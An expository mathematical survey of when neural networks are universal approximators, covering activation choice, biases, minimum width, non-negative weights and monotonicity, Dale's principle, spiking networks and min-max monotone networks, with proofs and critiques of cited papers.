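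Switching to a non-polynomial activation repairs this, but so does letting the depth grow. Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, proved that networks of unlimited depth are universal with any polynomial activation that is not affine. For $d$ inputs and one output, $d+3$ units per layer are enough. (An affine activation is beyond repair, because affine functions of affine functions are affine.)

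The construction uses some units to store values. With squaring units, $d$ units in each layer pass the inputs forward, one holds a running total, and two compute products using the identity $(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2 = 4xy$.

A squaring unit can also pass a number on almost unchanged, because

$$\frac{(1+hx)^2-1}{2h}=x+\frac{h}{2}x^2,$$

which is within 0.005 of $x$ on [−1, 1] when $h=0.01$. Over many layers the network can multiply its way to a polynomial of any degree, and polynomials approximate every continuous function on a compact region. Kidger and Lyons save one more unit for $z^2$, bringing the width down to $d+2$, with a longer argument that also builds $1/x$ out of squares.

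### Networks without biases

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If neither the hidden units nor the output have biases, this scaling passes through every layer:

$$N(\lambda x)=\lambda N(x)\quad\text{for all }\lambda\ge 0.$$

A ReLU network $N$ without biases is 0 at the origin and linear along each ray from it. On [0, 1] it can only compute $cx$ for some constant $c$, so $N(1)=2N(\tfrac12)$. The function $4x(1-x)$ equals 1 at ½ and 0 at 1. If $N$ approximates this function with uniform error $e$, then $N(\tfrac12)\ge 1-e$ and $N(1)\le e$. Therefore $2(1-e)\le e$, and the error is at least ⅔, however wide or deep the network is. Restoring only the output bias makes the network affine on [0, 1], and every affine function has a uniform error of at least ½.

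A single non-zero bias in the first of two hidden layers is enough to restore universality. One unit in that layer can have zero input weights and a bias of 1, so that its output is always 1. Each unit in the second hidden layer can then use its weight on this constant as a bias. The other first-layer units pass on the inputs as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and the second hidden layer acts as the single hidden layer in the classical theorems. Appending an input fixed at 1 also restores universality, because each ray from the origin then meets the region of inputs at most once, and linearity along rays no longer restricts the function.

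Removing biases affects networks with other activations differently. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$ for the sigmoid, a bias-free sigmoid network with one hidden layer satisfies $N(x)+N(-x)=2N(0)$, so it approximates $x^2$ on [−1, 1] with a maximum error of at least ½. Bias-free sigmoid networks with two hidden layers are universal, because a sigmoid unit with zero input weights outputs the constant ½, which can replace the missing biases. The activation tanh is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1, but a tanh unit with zero input weights outputs $\tanh(0)=0$, which cannot replace a bias. Bias-free tanh networks satisfy $N(-x)=-N(x)$ at every depth, so their maximum error in approximating $x^2$ on [−1, 1] is at least 1.

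### Fewer units per layer than inputs

Limiting the width can also destroy universality, even with biases and any number of hidden layers. A network with one input and width 1 is a chain of one-variable functions, alternately affine maps and activations. If the activation is non-decreasing, every function in the chain is either non-decreasing or non-increasing, and so is the whole network. The arch rises and then falls, so the network differs from it by at least ½ at some point. With ReLU, two units per layer are enough to approximate every continuous function of one input.

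Width 1 can also be enough with an unusual activation or with extra connections. Cai (2022), in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation*, constructed a zigzag activation whose graph contains every possible ordering of peak and valley heights. Width-1 networks with this activation are universal for functions of one input. Some layers stretch the input over a section with the right ordering, and later layers adjust the heights of its peaks and valleys.

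Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, pointed out that width 1 is enough for universality with any number of inputs if the network has skip connections, which carry values past intermediate layers. A hidden layer of $k$ units can then be replaced by $k$ hidden layers of one unit, each receiving the original input and adding to the output.

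Without skip connections, a network with $d$ inputs loses information that no later layer can recover if its first hidden layer has fewer than $d$ units. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) explains that $d-1$ weighted sums of $d$ inputs are all constant along at least one direction. On the unit disc, for example, a network of width 1 is constant along some diameter, where $\|x\|^2$ varies between 0 and 1, so its error in approximating $\|x\|^2$ is at least ½. Cai proved that width $d$ is necessary for every activation, continuous or not, and for average as well as uniform error.

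### Why width $d$ is not enough either

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved that networks with $d$ inputs and any continuous monotone activation need a width of at least $d+1$ for uniform approximation. For example, every such network with two inputs and width 2, whatever its depth, differs from $f(x)=\|x\|$ by at least ½ somewhere on the unit disc.

The proof follows the centre and the circle through the layers. Each step maps the centre to a point $p$ in the plane and the circle to a closed curve $C$. The *winding number*, which counts how many times $C$ goes round $p$, with a sign for direction, starts at 1. If the network's error is below ½, its output is below ½ at the centre and above ½ on the whole circle. So $p$ never lies on $C$, because otherwise the network would give the same output at the centre and at some point on the circle.

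An invertible affine map preserves the winding number, except that a reflection changes its sign. A non-invertible affine map flattens the plane onto a line or a point, so it sends all the points on some line through $p$ to a single point. A curve that winds round $p$ crosses every line through $p$, so the map would send $p$ to the same point as some point of $C$. The network therefore cannot contain such a map while the winding number is non-zero.

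A non-decreasing activation $\sigma$ can be applied gradually by moving each point $z$ in a straight line to $\sigma(z)$, so that at time $t$ it is at $(1-t)z+t\sigma(z)$. If two points $z$ and $y$ differ in some coordinate, say $z_i<y_i$, then $\sigma(z_i)\le\sigma(y_i)$, so their $i$-th coordinates stay in strict order until $t=1$. Therefore $p$ does not meet $C$ before $t=1$, and a whole number that varies continuously cannot change.

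The winding number is thus still 1 or −1 after the last hidden layer. The output is an affine function of the two remaining coordinates, below ½ at $p$ and above ½ on $C$, so a straight line separates the image of $p$ from the image of $C$. This is a contradiction, because a closed curve on one side of a line has winding number 0 around any point on the other side.

The constant ½ also has an error of ½, so no width-2 network does better than a constant. One more unit changes this. Take three vectors $u_1,u_2,u_3$ of length 1 at angles of 120° to each other. The network

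$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_3\cdot x)$$

is 0 at the centre and lies between 0.86 and 1 on the circle, and its error on the whole disc is below 0.14.

With three inputs, two interlocked rings replace the point and the circle, and their linking number replaces the winding number. In higher dimensions, linked spheres replace the rings.

### Earlier proofs and an experiment

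Ren and Lim present their proof as new, but not the bound, which earlier papers had established by studying *level sets*, the sets of points where a function takes a given value. Hanin and Sellke proved the bound for ReLU. They considered the set $S$ of inputs at which every unit of a width-$d$ network is active, and showed that $S$ is convex, that the network is affine on $S$ and that every bounded piece of a level set lies inside $S$. A bowl such as $\sum_j(x_j-\tfrac12)^2$ has spheres as level sets, so a network close to it would need a closed level surface around the bottom. Because $S$ is convex, it would also contain the region inside that surface, so the network would be affine there and could not dip to a minimum as the bowl does.

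*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) covers more activations, including every uniformly continuous one that one-to-one functions can approximate uniformly. If the activation is one-to-one and the weight matrices are invertible, the hidden layers map the input space one-to-one onto an open set, and each level set of the network corresponds to the intersection of that open set with a hyperplane. The level sets are therefore unbounded, and Johnson showed that this remains true in the limit. Adding a small multiple of arctan makes any non-decreasing activation strictly increasing, so Johnson's condition already includes almost every activation that Ren and Lim treat.

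*Expressiveness of Neural Networks Having Width Equal or Below the Input Dimension* (Beise and Dias Da Cruz, 2022) covers all continuous monotone activations. By its maximum principle, a width-$d$ network's largest and smallest values over a region occur on the region's boundary. The output at the centre of the disc is therefore no smaller than the smallest output on the circle, which gives the error of ½.

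Ren and Lim also trained width-3 networks to tell two thickened, interlocked rings apart, using 30 networks for each activation and depth. The best plain ReLU network classified 92.8% of held-out points correctly, while some networks with GELU, a smooth activation that dips before it rises, reached 100%. In a separate comparison, ReLU networks with skip connections also reached 100%. Skip connections let these networks fold space, because they can compute $|x|=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

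The ReLU ceiling of 92.8% must be partly due to training failing to find better networks. Ren and Lim attribute the ceiling to topology, but their theorem rules out only perfect separation of the rings. Kim and colleagues' result on average error, described below, implies that width-3 ReLU networks can make the misclassified share of the rings' volume arbitrarily small. Beise and Dias Da Cruz also note that width-2 ReLU networks can fit any finite set of points exactly.

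### How wide is wide enough

For ReLU and one output, width $d+1$ is both necessary and sufficient. In Hanin and Sellke's construction, $d$ units in each layer carry the inputs forward and the remaining unit updates a running value $y$. Each layer replaces $y$ by its maximum or minimum with some affine function $\ell(x)$, using

$$\max(y,\ell)=\ell+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-\ell),\qquad \min(y,\ell)=\ell-\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell-y).$$

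The approximation starts as a constant near one point. Each step then takes one maximum and one minimum to extend the region where it is accurate by a small piece, until that region covers the whole domain. If the target has $d$ inputs and changes by at most $\varepsilon$ over distances up to $\delta$, the depth is of order $(1/\delta)^{d+1}$. For two inputs, a target of slope at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about a million layers, ignoring constants.

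Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, showed that the minimum width is also exactly $d+1$ for several relatives of ReLU, including softplus, Leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope in place of the flat part) and ELU (which has an exponential curve there). Kidger and Lyons showed that width $d+2$ is enough for any continuous non-polynomial activation that has a continuous, non-zero derivative at some point. By these bounds, the minimum width for the sigmoid and tanh is either $d+1$ or $d+2$.

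If only the average error has to be small, one unit fewer is enough. Kim and colleagues proved that for ReLU on a cube with $d\ge2$ inputs and one output, the minimum width is $d$. On the disc, a width-2 network can approximate $\|x\|$ closely everywhere except in a thin corridor from the centre to the edge, where its values stay low. The network then takes its smallest value on the boundary, as the maximum principle requires, and narrowing the corridor reduces its contribution to the average error. In the general construction, one part of the network compresses the input into a single number and another part turns this number into an approximate target value.

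*Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to sigmoid, tanh, sine and all non-affine polynomials. The bounded region matters here too, because *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (2020) found that ReLU networks need width $d+1$ when the error is measured over the entire input space.

Discontinuous activations lower the minimum width for uniform error too. Cai mixed ReLU units with floor units, which round down to a whole number, and obtained universality at width $d$ for $d\ge2$. The topological proof does not apply, because a jump in the activation can break the curve $C$ into pieces. The minimum widths for $d\ge2$ inputs and one output are as follows.

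| Activation | Uniform error, bounded region | Average error, cube |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Leaky ReLU, ELU, softplus | $d+1$ | $d$ |
| Sigmoid, tanh | $d+1$ or $d+2$ | $d$ |
| $z^2$ | between $d$ and $d+2$ | $d$ |
| ReLU and floor units mixed | $d$ | $d$ |

The two error measures also differ when there are more outputs than inputs. With one input and two outputs, the target is a path in the plane. ReLU networks of width 2 can approximate every such path on average, but not uniformly if the path crosses itself, because any path close enough to it also crosses itself and a width-2 ReLU network is a limit of paths that never do. Kim and colleagues proved more generally that uniform approximation needs a width of at least $d_y+1$ when the number of outputs $d_y$ is greater than the number of inputs but at most twice as large.

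### Which failures more units can cure

Adding units to a layer lets a network sum more functions, and adding layers lets it compose more. Either change helps only if the added sums or compositions can break the property that limits the network.

Networks with a non-affine polynomial activation need more layers, because composing polynomials raises their degree and adding them does not.

Narrow networks with monotone activations need wider layers to be universal, and extra depth does not help. A composition of monotone functions is monotone, but a sum of them, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$, can rise and then fall. Similarly, the level sets of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ in the plane are unbounded straight lines, while those of $|x_1|+|x_2|$ are squares, which are bounded.

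Every bias-free ReLU network $N$ satisfies $N(\lambda x)=\lambda N(x)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Adding or composing such networks preserves this property, so they are not universal, however many units they have and however those units are arranged. Adding units also fails to restore universality in networks with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations, even when the biases are unrestricted.

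## Why non-negative weights force the output to be monotone

Call a network *non-negative* if its weights are all at least zero and its activations never decrease. Suppose that two inputs satisfy $x\le y$ in the coordinatewise order. At any unit in the first hidden layer, the affine parts for the two inputs differ by

$$(w\cdot y+b)-(w\cdot x+b)=\sum_j w_j(y_j-x_j)\ge 0,$$

because every term is a product of two non-negative numbers. The bias cancels, so it can take any value. The activation never decreases, so the unit's output for $y$ is at least its output for $x$. This is true of every unit in the layer, so $h_1(x)\le h_1(y)$. These two lists are the inputs to the second hidden layer, where the same argument gives $h_2(x)\le h_2(y)$. Continuing up to the output gives $N(x)\le N(y)$, so the network is monotone, however wide or deep it is.

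*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves this theorem and extends it to other architectures. A convolutional layer is an affine map that reuses the same weights at many positions, max-pooling replaces a group of values with the largest, and a skip connection adds an earlier value to a later one. With non-negative weights, none of these operations can reverse the order of two inputs.

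The theorem requires a non-decreasing activation. For example, a single GELU unit with weight 1 and bias 0 falls from about −0.05 at $x=-2$ to −0.17 at $x=-0.75$.

Engineers had already used non-negative weights to make models monotone, for example in stock prediction. Wang and colleagues say they were the first to use this property to prove explicitly that non-negative networks are not universal approximators.

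### XOR

Their counterexample is a continuous version of XOR on the unit square,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2,$$

which equals 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of two independent events, $f$ is the probability that exactly one of them happens.

Let $N$ be a non-negative network that approximates $f$ with uniform error $e$. Then $N(1,0)\ge 1-e$ and $N(1,1)\le e$. But $(1,0)\le(1,1)$, so $N(1,0)\le N(1,1)$. Hence $1-e\le e$, and the error is at least ½. The constant ½ achieves this error because $f$ stays between 0 and 1 on the square, so no non-negative network approximates $f$ better than a constant does.

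Wang and colleagues use the same argument to rule out every error below ½. They also say it applies to errors above ½. The constant function ½ is a counterexample, but their theorem doesn't depend on that claim.

A non-negative network also fails if it only has to classify the four corners by comparing its output with a threshold. If the output at (1, 0) is above the threshold, so is the output at (1, 1). It can get at most three corners right, as OR does.

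### Half of the largest drop

The XOR argument used only two points, and it works for any target that falls somewhere as its inputs rise. For a continuous function $f$ on a compact region $K$, define the largest drop as

$$D=\max\{f(x)-f(y): x\le y,\ x,y\in K\}.$$

$D$ is zero exactly when $f$ is monotone. The smallest uniform error that a monotone function can achieve is $D/2$.

No monotone $N$ can have error below $D/2$. If $N$ has error $e$ and the largest drop, $D=f(x)-f(y)$, occurs at a pair $x\le y$, then $f(x)-e\le N(x)\le N(y)\le f(y)+e$, so $D\le 2e$.

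The following function achieves the error $D/2$:

$$g(x)=\max\{f(u):u\le x,\ u\in K\}-\frac D2.$$

Raising $x$ only adds points $u$ to the set over which the maximum is taken, so $g$ is monotone. The maximum is at least $f(x)$, because $u=x$ is one of the points, and at most $f(x)+D$, because no drop exceeds $D$. Subtracting $D/2$ from the maximum gives $g(x)$, which therefore lies between $f(x)-D/2$ and $f(x)+D/2$.

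Suppose, for example, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, dips to 0.8 and then climbs to 2. The largest drop is 0.2, so the best monotone error is 0.1. The function $g$ stays 0.1 below $f$ until $f$ first reaches 1, remains at 0.9 while $f$ dips and returns to 1, and then stays 0.1 below $f$ again. For the arch $4x(1-x)$ the drop is 1, which gives the error of ½ found earlier.

The largest drop may occur only when several inputs rise together. The function $-x_1-x_2$ on the unit square falls by at most 1 when one input rises, but by 2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the best monotone approximation has error 1. Checking one input at a time can therefore underestimate the error.

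The problem of finding the best monotone approximation predates its use in neural networks. *Box-constrained monotone L∞-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing* (del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán, 2019) credits Ubhaya with best monotone approximations in the uniform norm. *L∞ Isotonic Regression for Linear, Multidimensional, and Tree Orders* (Stout, 2015) treats the version for finitely many data points. For the values 4, 1 and 3 at three successive points, the largest drop is 3 and the smallest possible error is 1.5. The function $g$ equals 2.5 at all three points, but other solutions exist because the value at the last point can be anything from 2.5 to 4.5.

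Stout gives an algorithm that finds a best monotone fit to $n$ points on a grid in time proportional to $n$. Before training a model, one can therefore compute a limit on how closely any monotone model can fit a given data set.

If $f$ is continuous on the unit cube, so is $g$. By the theorem of Mikulincer and Reichman, non-negative threshold networks can therefore achieve an error arbitrarily close to $D/2$. Non-negative ReLU networks generally do worse because they can compute only convex functions.

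### Boundaries that a non-negative network cannot draw

A classifier with one output can assign a point $x$ to class 1 if $N(x)$ reaches some threshold and to class 0 otherwise. If $N$ is monotone, raising a point's coordinates never moves it out of class 1, so the class changes at most once along any increasing path. Wang and colleagues derive three geometric limits from this property.

With two inputs, no part of the boundary between the classes can slope upwards. For example, a non-negative network cannot compute whether $x_1>x_2$, because the points (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7) form an increasing sequence but the correct answers are no, yes and no. In any number of dimensions, a flat piece of boundary $a\cdot x+b=0$ is impossible if two entries of $a$ have opposite signs, because raising one of those two coordinates crosses the boundary and then raising the other crosses back.

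One class also cannot fill a region that the other class surrounds, such as a disc in the middle of a square, because the class would have to change twice along a horizontal line through the disc. A quarter disc in the corner at (0, 0) is possible, because an increasing path can leave it but never enter it.

Finally, neither class can consist of separate pieces, which rules out XOR again. Wang and colleagues prove this by cases, but a shorter argument works on a box. The straight line from any point of class 1 to the box's highest corner never decreases in any coordinate, so it stays in class 1. These lines all meet at that corner, so they connect the class. Lines to the lowest corner connect class 0 in the same way.

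Wang and colleagues state this last result for every compact domain, but it fails on some. On the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), no two points are comparable, so monotonicity imposes no restriction. The non-negative network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.7)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.7)$ is positive near both ends of the segment and zero in the middle, so the positive class has two separate pieces.

### Inhibition in nervous systems

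Positive weights correspond to excitatory connections, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and negative weights to inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. Wang and colleagues argue from this correspondence that brains could compute fewer functions without inhibition.

Wang and colleagues give the example of the jellyfish, whose neurons are connected only by excitatory synapses. A jellyfish still adapts its behaviour, but by changing the properties of ion channels in its cells rather than by inhibition. It swims slowly with weak, rhythmic contractions while feeding, and escapes with much stronger ones after a strong mechanical stimulus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limited capacity of such systems plausibly explains why brains with both excitatory and inhibitory connections largely replaced them.

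Wang and colleagues also imagine a deer that must tell toxic leaves from edible ones. The toxic leaves are either green and straight or red and curved, and the edible leaves are either green and curved or red and straight. With one input for colour and one for shape, this is XOR, and an excitatory feedforward network cannot solve it. They also describe any task that depends on two binary features as an XOR task. This is wrong, since AND depends on both features and a single threshold unit with non-negative weights computes it.

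The conclusion about the deer also depends on how its senses encode the leaves. If separate inputs signal green, red, straight and curved, with values 0 or 1, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{green}+\text{curved}-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red}+\text{straight}-1)$$

is 1 for edible leaves and 0 for toxic ones, and all its weights are positive. Complementary signals of this kind can replace every negative weight in a threshold circuit, with at most twice as many gates, as *Quantum Neural Networks* describes. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim, that excitatory feedforward networks cannot compute some functions of the inputs they receive. It doesn't establish why inhibition evolved.

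### One negative weight can be enough

Wang and colleagues show that a network with three hidden units can solve XOR after a change of sign in a single output weight. Two ReLU units are enough to get the four corners right:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

This equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At the centre of the square, however, it equals 1, while the continuous XOR function equals ½. A closer approximation needs more units, but no more negative weights, because

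$$x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2=(x_1+x_1^2+x_2+x_2^2)-(x_1+x_2)^2.$$

Both bracketed expressions are monotone on the unit square, and sums of ReLU units with non-negative weights can approximate each of them. If one more unit adds up the terms that approximate $(x_1+x_2)^2$, only that unit's output weight has to be negative.

The same construction works for every continuous target. As explained earlier, ReLU networks with one hidden layer remain universal if their input weights must be non-negative but their output weights are free. Such a network outputs $P-Q+c$, where $P$ is the weighted sum of the units with positive output weights, $-Q$ is the weighted sum of those with negative ones, and $c$ is the output bias. We can add a second hidden layer with two ReLU units, one receiving $P$ and the other $Q$. Neither quantity is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output unit then computes $P-Q+c$,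 and its weight of $-1$ on $Q$ is the only negative weight in the network.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers and one negative weight is therefore universal if the negative weight is in the right place. If that weight connects an input to a hidden unit instead, the output is still monotone in all the other inputs.

Logic circuits need more negations. *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014) recalls that circuits made only of AND and OR gates compute exactly the monotone Boolean functions, which is the Boolean counterpart of the constraint on non-negative networks. Morizumi (2008), in *A Note on the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions in Boolean Formulas*, reports that Markov proved in 1958 that $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ NOT gates are enough for any function of $n$ variables. Markov also found the exact number for each function, which *Some Extensions of the Inversion Complexity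 of Boolean Functions* (2015) gives as

$$\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of times that the function falls from 1 to 0 along an increasing sequence of inputs. XOR falls once, so it needs one NOT gate. The parity of ten bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, falls five times as the bits switch on one by one, so it needs three.

A ReLU network computes the same parity with one negative weight. Let $s$ be the number of bits equal to 1, and take

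$$P=s+2\sum_{k=2,4,6,8}\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k),\qquad Q=2\sum_{k=1,3,5,7,9}\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k).$$

The difference $P-Q$ zigzags between 0 and 1. A single subtraction produces all five falls because a ReLU unit can pass on any non-negative number, whereas a NOT gate passes on one bit. However, $P$ and $Q$ can become large. At $s=10$, both equal 50, so their difference is 0.

### Counting negative weights in spiking networks

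Units in a spiking network communicate by brief pulses called spikes. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which each incoming spike adds its weight to a unit's potential, which decays between spikes and cannot fall below zero. If the potential exceeds 1, the unit fires and its potential resets to zero.

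Because of the reset, extra excitation can remove an output spike. Consider a unit with one input of weight 1. If input spikes arrive at times 2 and 3, its potential is exactly 1 at time 2, which is not enough to fire, and slightly more than 1 at time 3, so it fires then. Adding an input spike at time 1 makes the unit fire at time 2 instead. Its potential then resets, so it does not fire at time 3. The order-preservation theorem therefore does not apply to these networks, and whether they need negative weights requires a separate proof.

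Hundrieser and colleagues proved that a spiking network needs at least two negative weights to pass on only the first of three suitably timed spikes. If all weights are non-negative, every unit passes on either no spikes, only the second, or all three. A single negative weight could change this pattern only if it came from a unit that fires only at the second spike, but such a unit cannot suppress the third.

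They also asked how many negative weights are enough to select any given subset of the first $m$ spikes. Their smallest construction uses on the order of $\sqrt m$ neurons and $\sqrt m$ negative weights. For an input with exactly $m$ spikes, another construction needs at most $2\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ negative weights, or 20 for $m=1000$, but its number of neurons grows like $m\log^2m$.

The construction with few negative weights isolates each spike. Some of its units pass on every second spike and others merge two spike trains, and neither operation needs a negative weight. Removing one train's spikes from another needs one negative weight. The network uses one removal to separate the odd-numbered spikes from the even-numbered ones, then isolates every spike in the later half by repeatedly merging trains and passing on every second spike. A second removal deletes the later half, and the procedure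 repeats on the remaining spikes. There are about $\log_2m$ rounds, each with two removals.

Hundrieser and colleagues note that the cortex also has more excitatory than inhibitory neurons, typically in a ratio of 4 to 1. The comparison is loose because their results are about weights rather than neurons, and because the ratio of positive to negative weights in their construction grows with $m$ when the number of spikes to pass on is proportional to $m$.

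### Dale's principle

Biological neurons obey a different sign constraint, called *Dale's principle*. As *Effect in the spectra of eigenvalues and dynamics of RNNs* (2022) explains, each neuron has a fixed set of neurotransmitters, which makes its effect on other neurons either excitatory or inhibitory. In a network, this means that all of a unit's outgoing weights have the same sign, which can differ between units.

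Any network can satisfy this rule in its hidden layers without changing the function it computes. If a hidden unit sends its output to two later units with weights 3 and −2, we can replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, and therefore the same output. One copy keeps the outgoing weight 3 and the other keeps −2. Each earlier unit that fed the original now connects to both copies with the same weight, so the split creates no new conflict of signs. Splitting every hidden unit at most doubles their number, a bound that Hundrieser and colleagues also give for spiking networks. Since the function is unchanged, a universal family of networks remains universal.

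Inputs need separate treatment because the network does not compute them and cannot copy them by itself. An input with positive weights to some units and negative weights to others must either be exempt from Dale's principle or be supplied twice, with one copy for each sign. Alternatively, all input weights can be non-negative, so that every input is excitatory. The ReLU network with a single negative weight does this and obeys Dale's principle throughout. Its only inhibitory unit is the one that carries $Q$.

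Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can remain universal under other strong restrictions on their weights. They remain universal with probability 1 if we draw the first-layer weights at random from a suitable range and then fix them. They can also remain universal if we limit the absolute values of the output weights to any positive bound, however small.

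The biological rule also assumes that a neuron's activity is never negative. A tanh unit with positive outgoing weights would inhibit the units it feeds whenever its output was negative. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) therefore represents each signed quantity by two non-negative channels, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. For example, the value −0.3 becomes 0 in the "on" channel and 0.3 in the "off" channel. Small circuits of excitatory and inhibitory units process these pairs in every layer, and the same kind of circuit carries the feedback signals used for learning.

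Dale's principle can still limit a network with a fixed number of units, since the splitting argument may need twice as many. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simply assigning each unit a fixed sign often makes training slower or less stable and worsens performance. It also found that the rule can be a useful bias in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. *Effect in the spectra of eigenvalues and dynamics of RNNs* reports a related 2022 hypothesis that networks violating Dale's principle can compute more flexibly, particularly when they are small.

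## Monotone networks that reach every monotone function

Non-negative networks are always monotone, but they cannot always approximate every monotone function. With threshold units, whether they can depends on the number of hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough for one input, but two inputs require two hidden layers, and three or more inputs require three.

For one input, the staircase of threshold units described earlier is enough, because its output weights are all nonnegative when the target is nondecreasing.

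### Why one hidden layer fails with two inputs

Take the target $\min(x_1,x_2)$ on the square $[0,2]^2$. It equals 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Consider a single hidden unit with weights $w_1,w_2\ge0$ and any non-decreasing activation. Its weighted sum is $w_1+w_2$ at (1, 1), $2w_1$ at (2, 0) and $2w_2$ at (0, 2). Since $w_1+w_2$ is the average of $2w_1$ and $2w_2$, it is no larger than the larger of the two. The unit's output at (1, 1) is therefore at most the larger of its outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its output at (0, 0) is at most the smaller of them. Adding these two inequalities gives an inequality for the unit, and non-negative output weights carry it over to the whole network:

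$$N(1,1)+N(0,0)\le N(2,0)+N(0,2).$$

The output bias appears twice on each side, so it cancels. If $N$ approximates the target with uniform error $e$, the left side is at least $1-2e$ and the right side is at most $2e$. Hence $e\ge\tfrac14$, however many units the network has. The same bound holds with more inputs, because we can hold the extra ones at 0.

Halving all distances in the same argument gives an error of at least 1/8 on the unit square. Mikulincer and Reichman report that *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniels and Velikova, 2010) had already given a monotone function on the unit square that sigmoid networks of this kind approximate with an error of at least 1/8.

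The origin is essential to the argument. Mikulincer and Reichman's own example has only three points, with value 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and value 1 at (1, 1). Their proof sets the output bias to 0, and they describe the general case as straightforward. But if $H$ is the threshold activation, the network

$$H(x_1-1)+H(x_2-1)-1$$

fits all three points. It equals −1 at the origin, so requiring the value 0 there rules it out and repairs the example. Their version for $d$ inputs has the same gap, and adding the origin closes it too.

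A second hidden layer makes this target easy. The minimum is at least $t$ exactly when both inputs are, and this condition describes a quadrant with its corner at $(t,t)$. A first-layer unit can switch only along a straight line, but a second-layer unit can combine two of them:

$$H\bigl(H(x_1-t)+H(x_2-t)-2\bigr).$$

This equals 1 on the quadrant and 0 elsewhere. Twenty such units, for $t=0.1,0.2,\dots,2$, each with output weight 0.1, approximate the minimum to within 0.1.

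### Min-max networks

The earliest of these universality results used a different kind of network. Sill (1998), in *Monotonic Networks*, divided a set of affine functions with non-negative weights into groups. The network takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups:

$$N(x)=\min_k\,\max_j\,\bigl(w_{kj}\cdot x+b_{kj}\bigr).$$

Maxima and minima of monotone functions are monotone, so $N$ is too. The maxima produce convex parts of the surface and the minimum produces concave ones. For example, the ramp is $\min(\max(0,x),1)$, which has one group containing 0 and $x$ and another containing only the constant 1. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ needs two groups with one affine function each.

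Sill proved that min-max networks can approximate every monotone function $f$ on the unit cube that has bounded partial slopes. The proof places a grid with spacing $\delta$ on the cube and assigns a group to each grid point $s$. The group contains the constant $f(s)$ and, for each input $i$, the steep function

$$f(s)+\gamma(x_i-s_i),$$

where $\gamma$ is large enough that a step of length $\delta$ raises the function by more than the whole range of $f$. The group's maximum is therefore exactly $f(s)$ when $x\le s$. Once any coordinate of $x$ exceeds that of $s$ by $\delta$ or more, the maximum is at least as large as any value of $f$.

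Now let $s^-$ and $s^+$ be the lowest and highest corners of the grid cell that contains $x$. The group for $s^+$ outputs $f(s^+)$, so $N(x)\le f(s^+)$. No group outputs less than $f(s^-)$. If $s\ge s^-$, the constant in its group is already that large. Otherwise some coordinate of $s$ is at least $\delta$ below that of $s^-$, and one of the steep functions takes over. Therefore

$$f(s^-)\le N(x)\le f(s^+).$$

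Because $f$ is monotone, $f(x)$ lies between the same two values, and the error is at most their difference. With two inputs and partial slopes of at most 1, a spacing of 0.05 keeps the error within 0.1 and requires 400 groups of three affine functions.

Sill tested the design by predicting the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds, on a scale from 1 to 16, from ten financial ratios. Across 200 splits into training and test data, the best min-max network had an average test error of 3.43, against 4.09 for a linear model. Ordinary networks fitted the training data much more closely but had test errors between 4.22 and 5.57, or about 3.8 when training stopped early. The monotonicity constraint probably reduced overfitting, but it may not explain the whole advantage, because the min-max networks started from the fitted linear model while the ordinary ones started from small random weights.

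Min-max networks are hard to train because each training example affects only the affine function that determines its output. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), says they are very difficult to train and not used in practice. It reports that a min-max network classified 67.8% of cases correctly on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, against 69.2% for the paper's own design, and 75% against 89% on a heart-disease data set. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions, so that each example can affect all the affine functions. The smooth networks retain the approximation property.

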